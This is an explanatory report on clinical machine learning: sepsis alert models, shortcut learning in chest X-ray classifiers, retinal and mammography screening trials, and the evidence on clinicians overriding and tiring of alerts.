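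The Spanish team also tested whether each of 61 measurements differed between episodes with and without sepsis in nine departments. In the emergency department 58 did, but in intensive care only 23 did. Only lactate differed in every department. The white cell count did not differ reliably among cancer patients, which the team thinks is probably due to chemotherapy. A standard consciousness score did not differ in the hospital as a whole but did in eight of the nine departments.

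Sample size explains part of this pattern. In a large department, even a small difference can be statistically significant. The estimate of BIAlert's accuracy in intensive care is very uncertain, which suggests that few patients there were available for testing. Still, the results for cancer patients and for the consciousness score show why giving each variable a single weight, as version 1 did, can fail within one hospital.

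BIAlert's label came from a team of sepsis specialists who reviewed suspected cases within hours, so it avoids the problems of billing codes. But the model used data from the 48 hours before the specialists confirmed the diagnosis, when doctors may already have been ordering tests for sepsis. The results describe recognition around the time of diagnosis and may not hold for a warning hours earlier. The reported PPV of 73% also cannot be compared with the figures for Epic's model. The PPV, the sensitivity of 83.6% and the specificity of 91.6% together imply that about 21% of the test cases had sepsis, whereas the hospital's rate was 5.4% of episodes. At that rate, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 36%.

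### Sepsis that begins in hospital

The patients these models rank least well are often those at greatest risk. At the Palma hospital, 46% of sepsis protocol activations occurred outside the emergency department. Mortality among patients with an activation was 24.8% in intensive care and 13.5% on general wards, compared with 10.4% in the emergency department.

Wong and colleagues found the same divide between health systems. Version 2 was less accurate at Michigan and Oregon, where patients stayed longer and more sepsis began after they left the emergency department. They think the model is probably better at identifying infections patients already have when they arrive than infections that develop in hospital, because earlier research had found hospital-acquired infections more complex. With only four health systems, they could not separate the effect of where infections began from other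 differences between the sites.

Local retraining fits a model to a health system's average patients and practices, such as how often sepsis occurs, which tests doctors order and what a missing result tends to mean. It does not fit all patients equally well. If most of the training encounters come from the emergency department, the model mainly fits patients who arrive ill or soon go home. A hospital could train a separate narrow model for ward patients, or adjust weights and thresholds for each department. Borges-Sa and colleagues propose the second approach but have not tested it.

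The weaker results on the wards and in intensive care have at least two possible explanations. Dutta and colleagues attribute them to the patients, most of whom are already at high risk and have similar abnormal measurements. If so, even a model with more information might struggle to rank them. The structured data may also lack the decisive facts. A surgeon may know that an operation was difficult and that a bowel leak is likely, while the model receives only a raised pulse and a white cell count that would be normal after surgery. Training on more records of the same kind would not add this information. Dutta and colleagues suggest that future versions might improve by using doctors' and nurses' notes. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by adding the notes for patients who develop sepsis on the ward and changing nothing else.

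## How imaging classifiers learn the hospital instead of the disease

The designers of a sepsis model choose which facts it will use. An image classifier takes in the whole picture, without anyone deciding which parts matter. Besides signs of illness, an X-ray contains traces of the machine, the ward and the treatment, and a classifier may come to rely on those traces.

### From pixels to a probability

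A computer stores an X-ray as a grid of numbers that give the brightness of each point. Most of the classifiers described below are convolutional neural networks, which slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. At each position the network multiplies the weights by the brightness values underneath and adds the results, so the total is high where the picture resembles the filter. Early filters respond to edges and spots. Later filters take the output of earlier ones and respond to larger shapes, such as a rib or a white patch in a lung. The final layer computes a logistic score like the one for heart attacks, using these shapes instead of age and blood pressure.

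Developers usually start with a network already trained on everyday photographs and train it further on X-rays labeled with a diagnosis. For each batch of X-rays, the software calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the error, then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. DenseNet-121, a popular network, has about seven million weights, so nobody can look through them for a mistake the way a doctor could look up the weight for asthma in a logistic score.

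This procedure does not limit the classifier to evidence from the lungs. Using any feature that correlates with the label in the training images reduces the error, whether or not the feature is part of the disease. Researchers call a correlated feature that is not part of the disease a shortcut. Images held back from the same source usually contain the same shortcut, so using it raises the classifier's score on the developers' own test.

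### Pneumonia and the hospital of origin

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions. The share labeled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% in a network of Indiana clinics. They trained one model on the Mount Sinai X-rays, one on the NIH X-rays and one on both, then measured each model's AUROC on new X-rays.

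| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Within each hospital, the network trained on data from both was no better than the one trained on that hospital alone. Its high overall AUROC of 0.931 comes from pairs of patients at different hospitals. About 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and 80% of those without pneumonia came from the NIH, so a classifier can get most pairs right by ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient. A rule that did only this, without using the images, had an AUROC of 0.861.

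The value of the shortcut follows from the logit. If a finding in the lungs is equally strong evidence at both hospitals, then

logit(risk given the X-ray) = logit(pneumonia rate at the hospital) + ln(strength of the finding)

With rates of 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at the NIH, a Mount Sinai patient's odds of having the disease are about 43 times an NIH patient's. Suppose a white patch in the lung multiplies the odds by 10. A patient with the patch then has an 84% risk at Mount Sinai and an 11% risk at the NIH. Both figures are correct if the labels are. Knowing the hospital improves the risk estimate, but it can't help a doctor at Mount Sinai tell which of her own patients have the disease.

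A network trained to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 from NIH and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right, but covering it would not have been enough to hide the source. In a sample of NIH X-rays, each divided into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each sufficient to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

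To test whether networks used the hospital an X-ray came from to predict pneumonia, Zech and colleagues drew 10,000 patients each from Mount Sinai and the NIH and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two. When both hospitals had a pneumonia rate of 5%, the AUROC was 0.739 on new X-rays from the same hospitals and 0.732 on X-rays from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUROC rose to 0.899 on X-rays from the same hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because there were only 39 pneumonia cases there. The experiment is also of little help in understanding the network trained on all the data, which did better in Indiana than both of these networks and so may have learned more about pneumonia too.

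Local training, which helped Epic's sepsis model, would not remove this kind of shortcut. Within Mount Sinai, a network sorted 6,254 portable X-rays by whether they came from the wards or the emergency department, without error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% compared with 32.8%). The researchers learned only afterwards that the departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed.

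Some of the gap in pneumonia rates also came from differences in how people wrote and processed reports. Software that extracted diagnoses from Mount Sinai's reports counted an X-ray as pneumonia if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other sites.

### Covid-19 and the marker in the corner

Early in the pandemic, many teams reported networks that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a network to find out what it relied on. Like the earlier teams, they took X-rays with and without the disease from different sources. The 408 Covid-19 X-rays came from scientific papers and websites, and the 112,120 others came from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the two collections could therefore reveal the diagnosis. Joseph Janizek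 told the Allen School (2021), the team's department at the University of Washington, that this allows an AI system to "just learn to recognize datasets".

The network lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. A network trained on the Spanish X-rays also did worse on the first network's data, although its Covid-positive and Covid-negative patients came from the same region. Simpler networks did not transfer any better. Counting Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of Covid-19 in their X-rays did not help either.

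The researchers then edited individual X-rays. When they swapped the left-right markers between an X-ray of a patient with Covid-19 and one of a patient without it, the predicted odds of Covid-19 rose about a million-fold for the patient without the disease and fell by a factor of about 280 for the patient with it. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top edge of the image, where they tended to be in the Covid-19 collection, also raised the odds. These results come from single examples, so they don't show how often a marker decided the prediction.

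External validation may miss some of these shortcuts, because networks could also recognise a patient's sex or the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals. If men were more likely to have Covid-19 at both the original and new hospitals, part of a classifier's AUROC at the new ones could come from recognising men. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of the disease. This is a rough estimate, since they showed that the rest could depend on such cues but did not show how much of it did.

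Cropping out markers would not solve the problem either. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) found in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* that contrast and sharpness, which depend on the equipment and its settings, can act as shortcuts across the whole picture. These shortcuts probably harmed few patients. DeGrave told Imaging Technology News' *Medical AI models rely on shortcuts* that clinical use of the Covid-19 models was "rare or nonexistent", because doctors mostly diagnosed the disease with a laboratory test.

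### Chest drains

A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a tube, called a chest drain, to let the air out. The drain is easy to see on an X-ray, but by the time it appears there, someone has already diagnosed the pneumothorax.

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a widely copied network trained on the NIH collection. A radiologist who reviewed its errors noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain. He then labeled the test pictures for drains, and 80% of the pneumothorax cases had one. The AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without, and the PPV was 90% compared with 60%. The overall AUROC of 0.87 concealed the difference. (An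 80:20 mix of the two would average 0.91, so the three figures probably don't rest on identical comparisons, but the gap is too large for this to matter much.)

The network was worst at ranking untreated patients, who are the ones in danger. Like the blood culture order in the Epic Sepsis Model, the drain reflects what a clinician already thinks, so testing the network at a second hospital would probably not expose the problem either.

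*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) also found, in two other collections, that a network predicted a higher probability of pneumothorax when a drain was present, whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax. A better test uses equal numbers of patients with a pneumothorax and a drain, with only a pneumothorax, with only a drain, and with neither, so that the drain carries no information about the diagnosis. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) builds its test sets this way.

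### More information or less

In all these cases the classifier had too much information of the wrong kind. Zech and colleagues' classifier used the hospital of origin, which is institutional context, and this raised its AUROC on the pooled X-rays without improving diagnosis at either hospital. An extra input naming the hospital, ward or scanner would make the same shortcut easier for the network to use.

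Training a classifier to ignore a misleading cue can help it work at other hospitals. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) applied this method to the direction of the X-ray beam, which often differs between patients well enough to stand and patients in bed. During training, a second network learned to predict the beam direction from the classifier's output, while the classifier's weights were adjusted to make that prediction fail. The resulting classifier did better at outside hospitals than the standard version.

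The method requires developers to know which cue to remove. It also fails when the cue matches the diagnosis perfectly, as in the Covid-19 collections, because removing everything that distinguishes the sources removes the signs of disease too. Some cues are never recorded. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that checking accuracy by age, sex or other recorded facts will miss errors caused by properties of the image signal.

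Some hidden failures have nothing to do with shortcuts. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tested a hip-fracture network with an AUROC of 0.994. It caught 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, which were rare. More examples of subtle fractures might help, but patient records probably would not. Good overall results can also hide weak ones in general models that accept both images and text, as *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) found for particular chest findings.

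### Retinal screening in Thai clinics

An accurate classifier can also fail because of where people use it. Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels of the retina, can cause blindness, but doctors can treat it if they find it early. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures away, and results could take ten weeks. Google's classifier could in principle return a result in ten minutes, with an accuracy above 90%.

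For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics that used the system. The nurses had dozens of patients to photograph in poorly lit rooms, and the software rejected more than a fifth of all pictures for falling below a quality threshold. Patients with rejected pictures had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone without a car or paid time off. Nurses resented these referrals most when they could see no sign of disease in the picture themselves.

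Internet connections caused further delays. Each picture took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. One nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in the first two hours, though people had been waiting since six in the morning.

The classifier was arguably right to reject dark photographs, since they may hide the damage. No further fact about the patient would have made the pictures clearer. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that the team changed its procedure so that eye specialists reviewed the rejected pictures together with the patients' medical records before deciding who needed to travel. Patient context helped, but a person supplied it, and only for the pictures the software could not handle.

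Image quality and connections remained a problem in a larger study, although the classifier's accuracy held up. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* followed 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme between 2018 and 2020, with specialists checking every image. For sight-threatening retinopathy, the classifier had a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%. The specialists had almost the same specificity but a lower sensitivity of 84.8%. Between 8% and 39% of images still fell below the quality threshold, according to Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*.

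### Screening without an eye doctor

Some retinal tools are autonomous, so the software issues the result and no eye doctor has to interpret the photograph. American regulators cleared the first in 2018 after a trial with 900 primary care patients. Its sensitivity for more than mild retinopathy was 87.2% and its specificity was 90.7%. They cleared another, EyeArt, in 2020, and researchers later tested it on 30,000 consecutive patients at three British screening centres.

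If 10% of patients have the disease, the first tool's figures imply that about half of its referrals are correct and that 1.5% of the patients it clears have the disease. A sepsis alarm that was right half the time would be excellent. Errors here also have milder consequences, because a false positive leads to one eye examination and a missed case may be caught at the next screening.

A classifier's accuracy varies from place to place. Zech and colleagues cite an earlier study of retinal classifiers in which the AUROC ranged from 0.889 to 0.983 across external patient groups.

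### Mammography, twice

Early computer-aided mammography software, which marked suspicious spots for the radiologist to check, performed badly. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) found that specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% at clinics that installed it, which meant 30 more false alarms for every 1,000 women without cancer. Biopsies rose by about a fifth, with no clear increase in the number of cancers found. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) compared about 500,000 mammograms read with the software to 130,000 read without it. Sensitivity was 85.3% with it and 87.3% without it, and specificity was almost identical.

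The Swedish MASAI trial used newer software in a different way. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden. In the trial, the software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious findings. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that this reduced the reading workload by 44% and found 29% more cancers.

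Finding more cancers is not enough to show that screening has improved, since some might never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next round because screening missed them or they grew quickly afterwards. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results for almost 106,000 randomly assigned women in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* in January 2026.

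| | With the software | Two radiologists, no software |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval-cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the result is compatible with about a third fewer interval cancers or nearly a fifth more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new method if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, which they narrowly did. Lund University's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", is true of the number counted in the trial, but the statistics don't establish that the new method reduces missed cancers.

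Sensitivity, the share of all screening and interval cancers that were found at screening, rose significantly. The percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers with the software and 262 without it, a difference of 76, but the software group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at the next round, and some perhaps never. The abstract also reports fewer large and aggressive interval cancers, which is encouraging, but this result is only descriptive. Even so, a method that does about as well as two radiologists with 44% less reading is valuable where radiologists are scarce.

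Missing context explains little of the gap between the old software and the new, since both were narrow tools for finding cancer in mammograms. The algorithms improved, and MASAI also changed how readings were assigned, whereas the older software only added marks to the usual reading. The trial can't separate the effects of these two changes. Later evidence on how radiologists respond to software is relevant to the second.

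### What the successful tasks share

Technicians take retinal photographs and mammograms in much the same way each time, and a clinic can check the image quality before the patient leaves. In Zech and colleagues' data, by contrast, X-rays came from portable machines on the wards of one hospital and from outpatient clinics in another state.

The questions are also narrow. A retinal tool determines whether damage is more than mild, and the MASAI software sorted mammograms by risk and marked suspicious findings. Each answer leads to a set next step, such as a referral, another photograph next year or a second reader. *AI From hype to real world clinical value* (2026) attributes the progress of retinopathy screening to its fit with workflow and testing in actual use, as well as the importance of the problem. It also sees promise in software that uses more detailed scans to sort patients with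 many retinal conditions, but describes that software as still more dependent on the site.

Part of the reason for screening's record is also that most people screened have no diagnosis yet, so their images rarely show signs of treatment such as a chest drain. A classifier trained on hospital X-rays, by contrast, learns from patients whom doctors have already examined and often treated.

The Thai clinics had a narrow question and a trained classifier, but many of their images were not good enough, and some patients could not easily travel for the next step. A task that is standard in one country may need better lighting and faster internet to be standard in another.

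### Earlier scans and the reason for the request

Radiologists can usually compare a scan with earlier ones, look up the patient's history and read why a colleague asked for the scan. Zech and colleagues acknowledge that their networks had none of this information, and that a diagnosis of pneumonia requires an abnormal X-ray but also depends on symptoms.

A small round spot in the lung is probably a scar if it looked the same four years ago, but it may be cancer if it was absent last year. Today's image could be identical in both cases, so a classifier that uses only that image must give both patients the same risk, however large the network. Similarly, a table that omits injuries gives an injured Professor Glotz the same 90% chance of going to the cinema as when he is well.

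A patient's history changes the risk by the same arithmetic as the hospital of origin. Suppose again that a white patch multiplies the odds of pneumonia by 10. A patient with a fever and a cough, whose risk was 30% before the X-ray, now has a risk of 81%. For a patient who had the X-ray as a routine check before an operation, the risk rises from 1% to 9%. But unlike a metal token in the corner of the image, a fever distinguishes patients within one hospital and is likely to remain informative in the next.

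Some of the information the model lacks is in the original X-ray. Developers often shrink X-rays to 224 by 224 pixels to suit networks designed for photographs. Zech and colleagues warn that this erases useful findings and may make networks more likely to rely on shortcuts. A hospital could fix this without giving the model any other data.

Imaging requests and old reports can also contain shortcuts. A request may read "known pneumothorax, check position of drain", and last week's report may name the pneumonia that today's X-ray is meant to follow up. A model given these texts could score very well while adding nothing to what the doctor wrote. To measure how much history or earlier scans help, researchers would have to test the same classifier with and without them on the same patients, and report the results separately for patients not yet diagnosed.

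## How scores become alarms and alarms get ignored

Version 2 of Epic's sepsis model ranked patients much better than version 1, but most of its warnings were still false because sepsis is rare. The number of false warnings staff receive also depends on how often the software calculates a score and who gets the warning.

### The calculation for Michigan

At the University of Michigan, Wong and colleagues found that version 2 had a specificity of 83% at the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases. Of the patients in their analysis, 4.1% developed sepsis. The formula for positive predictive value then gives

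PPV = (0.60 × 0.041) / (0.60 × 0.041 + 0.17 × 0.959) = 0.0246 / 0.1876 = 0.13

Out of 1,000 patients, the model flags 25 of the 41 who develop sepsis and 163 of the 959 who don't. Most of its alarms are false, even though it flags only 17% of the patients without sepsis, because there are 23 times as many patients without sepsis as with it.

Even if the model flagged all 41 patients with sepsis at the same specificity, its PPV would be only 20%. For half of its warnings to be correct at the original sensitivity, it would need a specificity of 97.4%, which means flagging about 25 patients without sepsis instead of 163.

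The Michigan data cover about 32,600 hospital encounters in four months. At these rates the model flagged about 50 patients a day, and about seven of them went on to develop sepsis. A nurse who spent ten minutes checking each flagged patient would need more than eight hours a day.

### Counting patients or counting scores

The figure of 50 a day counts each patient once, however often the score crosses the threshold. The software calculates a new score every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays for three days gets 288 scores. An encounter-level evaluation reduces each stay to a single result, usually based on the highest score. A prediction-level evaluation treats every score as a separate forecast and checks whether sepsis began within a fixed period after it. The table gives results from both for the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied.

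| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median number of scores per patient | 93 | 83 | 16 | 11 |
| Patients flagged for each one who developed sepsis | 8 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Scores above the threshold for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Scores above the threshold for each one followed by sepsis within 4 hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |

The model and threshold are the same in every row, but the event's rarity differs. Michigan's rates imply that only about one score in 400 came in the four hours before sepsis began, while one patient in 24 developed sepsis at some point.

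At Michigan, about 4% of the scores not followed by sepsis were above the threshold, but only 17% of patients without sepsis ever crossed it. If each score independently had a 4% chance of being a false alarm, a patient with 93 scores would have a 98% chance of at least one. The false alarms therefore cluster in a minority of patients, who probably stay above the threshold for hours.

Tuttle and colleagues used both methods on the same patients at Tufts Medicine. For the prediction-level evaluation, they took each patient's highest score from the previous two hours at every hour of the stay and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight hours.

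| | One result per patient | One result per hour of the stay |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| PPV | 14.5% | 4% |
| False warnings for each correct one | 6 | 24 |

The patient-level figures overstate the model's performance in two ways. For a patient with sepsis, they use only the highest score from the eight hours before it began, which leaves out earlier false alarms. Suppose a man's score crosses the threshold on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, and he develops sepsis on Wednesday evening. The evaluation counts one correct warning and omits the two false alarms his nurses received. Patients without sepsis typically went home after less than five hours, so the model also had little time to raise false alarms about them.

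An AUROC of 0.62 is low even for a prediction-level evaluation. The four health systems reported 0.75 to 0.85 for predicting sepsis within 12 hours. They had trained the model on their own records, which Tufts had not, but the evaluation method may also explain some of the difference. Tuttle and colleagues calculated the AUROC separately for each hour of the stay and averaged the results, so they compared only patients who had been in hospital equally long. A pooled AUROC also rises when the model gives higher scores in the first hours, when most sepsis begins. The PPV of 4% is within the four systems' range of 3% to 5%.

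How to evaluate a score depends on how the hospital uses it. Patient-level figures make sense if staff put a flagged patient on a watch list once and leave her there. If the software interrupts a nurse each time the score is high, prediction-level figures are closer to what the nurse experiences.

### How often clinicians override warnings

Most research on how clinicians respond to warnings concerns drug interactions and allergies. The prescribing doctor can cancel the order or override the warning and continue. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a preprint that reviews 44 studies, estimates that clinicians override 79.8% of drug-interaction warnings. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. An earlier review of 16 studies, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction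 alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), reported a rate of 90%.

Allergy warnings do even worse. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) examined all 101,492 allergy warnings that prescribers received in 2023 at the University of Alabama at Birmingham's hospital. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. The warnings concerned 9,111 patients, about 11 each, and more than half involved opioids.

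A high override rate doesn't prove fatigue. If nine in ten warnings are irrelevant, an attentive doctor will override nine in ten. Fatigue matters when doctors also override the relevant one. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* reports that intensive-care staff override about 90% of interaction warnings and that about 84% of those overrides seem appropriate. Out of 100 warnings, then, staff override about 76 appropriately and about 14 inappropriately. If the ten they accept all call for action, staff override more than half of the 24 warnings that do.

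The share of overrides that are inappropriate is very uncertain. Estimates in the studies O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed range from 3.2% to over 90%, so the studies must have used different standards. Only five of the 44 studies looked at what happened to patients.

The reasons doctors give for overriding warnings are not very informative either. In Alabama, the most common choice from the menu was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", at 42.8%. Some of these doctors may have taken precautions, in which case the warning did some good even though the statistics count it as overridden. But physicians told Masud and colleagues informally that they often expect the false warnings and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default. Doctors chose "Allergy information not correct" for fewer than 1 in 200 overrides, although more than half of all the warnings concerned a drug the patient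 had received since the allergy was recorded.

Doctors also overrode warnings almost as often when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening, such as anaphylaxis, as when it was not (98.5% versus 98.9%).

### Too many warnings or too many irrelevant ones

Clinicians may stop responding to warnings because they get too many or because too few are relevant. Removing any warnings should help with the first problem, but to fix the second, a hospital has to work out which warnings are useless.

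Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, used the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City to compare two possible explanations for alert fatigue. One was cognitive overload, in which clinicians get too much information to pick out what is relevant. The other was desensitization, in which people respond less and less to a warning because they keep seeing it. The clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and almost 1,000 drug warnings.

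Clinicians' acceptance rate for reminders fell by 30% for each additional reminder per visit, and by 10% for each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. For example, a clinician who accepted 20% of reminders would accept about 10% if she received two more per visit, or about 13% if the share of repeats rose by 20 points. The number of patients clinicians saw made no difference.

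Ancker and colleagues found little sign of desensitization. Of the six new reminders they followed, only a flu vaccination reminder for older patients had an early peak in acceptance followed by a decline, and many of those patients had probably had the vaccine elsewhere by late in the season. In an earlier study that they cite, doctors' response rate to prompts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial did fall, from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

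The New York results suggest that the number of alerts and their relevance both matter, since the study estimated the two effects together. However, repetition is only a rough stand-in for irrelevance, and clinicians who received more reminders per visit may have received less useful ones. Clinicians who got more drug warnings per visit also accepted more reminders, which is hard to explain by number alone, though Ancker and colleagues suspect that this reflects patients who take many medicines. When clinicians had overridden a reminder the first time, they overrode its repeats 88% of the time, compared with 52% when they had accepted it, as one would expect if irrelevant reminders stayed irrelevant.

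The 2024 review found that override rates remained high even after changes that greatly reduced the number of interaction warnings. In another case that Ancker and colleagues cite, a children's hospital retired irrelevant interaction warnings, and pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%. Removing warnings that pharmacists always override could produce this drop even if they pay no more attention to the rest. If they override 93 of 100 warnings and the hospital removes 50 that they always override, they will override 43 of the remaining 50, which is 86%.

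Amusa and colleagues describe an early-warning score for patient deterioration at two Duke hospitals that generated 175,357 warnings, sometimes more than 100 in a day for one patient. Nurses ignored 86% of them. At the University of California, San Diego, a sepsis model called COMPOSER generated 1.65 warnings per nurse per month, and nurses acknowledged nearly all of them promptly and usually accepted them. The two systems also differed in accuracy and design, so the comparison cannot show whether nurses responded differently because of the number of warnings or their relevance.

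The number of warnings can also change quickly even when the model stays the same. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted version 1's warnings before and after each hospital's first Covid-19 case, with at most one warning per patient per day. From three weeks before that case to three weeks after it, the share of patients with a warning each day rose from 9% to 21%. The number of warnings rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

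Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed healthier patients and so raised the share of patients with a warning. But having fewer healthy patients cannot increase the number of warnings, so the sicker patients who arrived must have triggered the extra ones. The University of Michigan switched off the warnings in April 2020 after nurses complained. The study did not measure accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the complaints were about volume or relevance. Even a correct warning may have been of little use, because hospitals had designed their response to sepsis around bacterial infections.

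Researchers could separate the two accounts by randomly assigning some clinicians to receive fewer warnings with the same share of relevant ones, and others to receive the same number with a larger share of relevant ones. None of these studies did so. The evidence leans towards irrelevance as the reason clinicians ignore warnings, because cutting the number of warnings has often left override rates high, and workload itself had no effect in New York.

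### Removing and ranking warnings

The best evidence for removing low-value warnings comes from a randomised trial of 9,887 patients in Dutch intensive care units, which Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues report in *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care*. The units switched at different times to a system that warned doctors only about high-risk drug combinations. *Computerised decision support alerts for high risk drug combinations* reports that the number of these combinations given per 1,000 drug administrations fell by 12%. Staff also properly monitored more of the high-risk combinations that patients still received.

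This result is more convincing than a lower override rate because it concerns the drugs patients received. The trial shows that the remedy works, but the units' warnings became both fewer and more relevant, and it doesn't show which change was responsible. The remedy also required institutional context, which experts supplied once by listing the drug combinations that are dangerous in intensive care, where staff already watch patients closely.

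Tiering keeps the less important warnings but makes them easier to get past. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* examined a hospital where the software sorted prescribing problems into three levels.

| Level | Warnings | Prescriptions intercepted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 3,321 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 37,039 | 54.2% |
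| Reminder | 52,146 | 517 | 1.0% |

Reminders made up 42% of the total but only about 1% of interceptions, so the hospital could have removed them all and lost very little. The table doesn't show that doctors paid more attention to mandatory warnings, since these are presumably harder to get past, and the levels covered different kinds of problem. Unlike the Dutch trial, the hospital had no randomised comparison group.

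### Silencing warnings for a few hours

Silencing stops the software from repeating a warning about the same patient for a set time. In an invented example, ten patients stay above the threshold for eight hours, and one of them develops sepsis at the end. With a score every 15 minutes, staff get 320 warnings, 32 of them about the patient with sepsis. If each warning silences repeats for the next eight hours, staff get ten warnings, one of them about that patient. The number of warnings falls by 97%, but nine in ten are still false. Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence at their four health systems and found that it greatly reduced the number of warnings, but the PPV was still low.

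Silencing can also block a useful warning. Suppose the software stays silent for eight hours after each alarm, and a patient's score crosses the threshold at 1:00, but sepsis begins at 9:30. A study that credits only warnings within eight hours of onset counts the 1:00 alarm as false. The software cannot warn again until 9:00, half an hour before onset. At Tufts, an eight-hour silence reduced the prediction-level AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, which Tuttle and colleagues attribute to early false alarms suppressing later warnings.

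The drop probably overstates the harm. Silencing mostly affects patients with high scores, and the patients who remain are harder to rank. If sepsis begins during the eight hours of silence, staff have already received a warning that was correct by the study's own rule. A hospital could reduce the remaining risk by letting the software alert staff again during that period if a score rises sharply.

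### Sending warnings to someone else

Some warnings are relevant but go to the wrong person. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a prompt to check a new patient's home medicines that appeared if a physician opened the task before the pharmacist had finished. A similar prompt appeared when an outpatient doctor opened a hospital patient's record. Correcting such errors requires knowing who does what in that hospital, and usually changing one rule.

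Timing has a similar effect. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians said they quickly dismissed warnings that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it to do something else. One said the warnings caused no fatigue because nobody relied on them.

A hospital can also send sepsis warnings to a small team whose job is to check them, as Duke does with the nurses who watch the Sepsis Watch dashboard. The share of false alarms stays the same, but other staff aren't interrupted, and someone who expects six false alarms for each real case is less likely to start ignoring them. Amusa and colleagues report high engagement among these nurses but note that Duke published no figures for it. They also describe a surgical intensive care unit where a warning allowed nurses to page a doctor, a pharmacist and the charge nurse together.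 Time to antibiotics fell from 4.2 hours to 1.6, although the study was small and had no concurrent control group.

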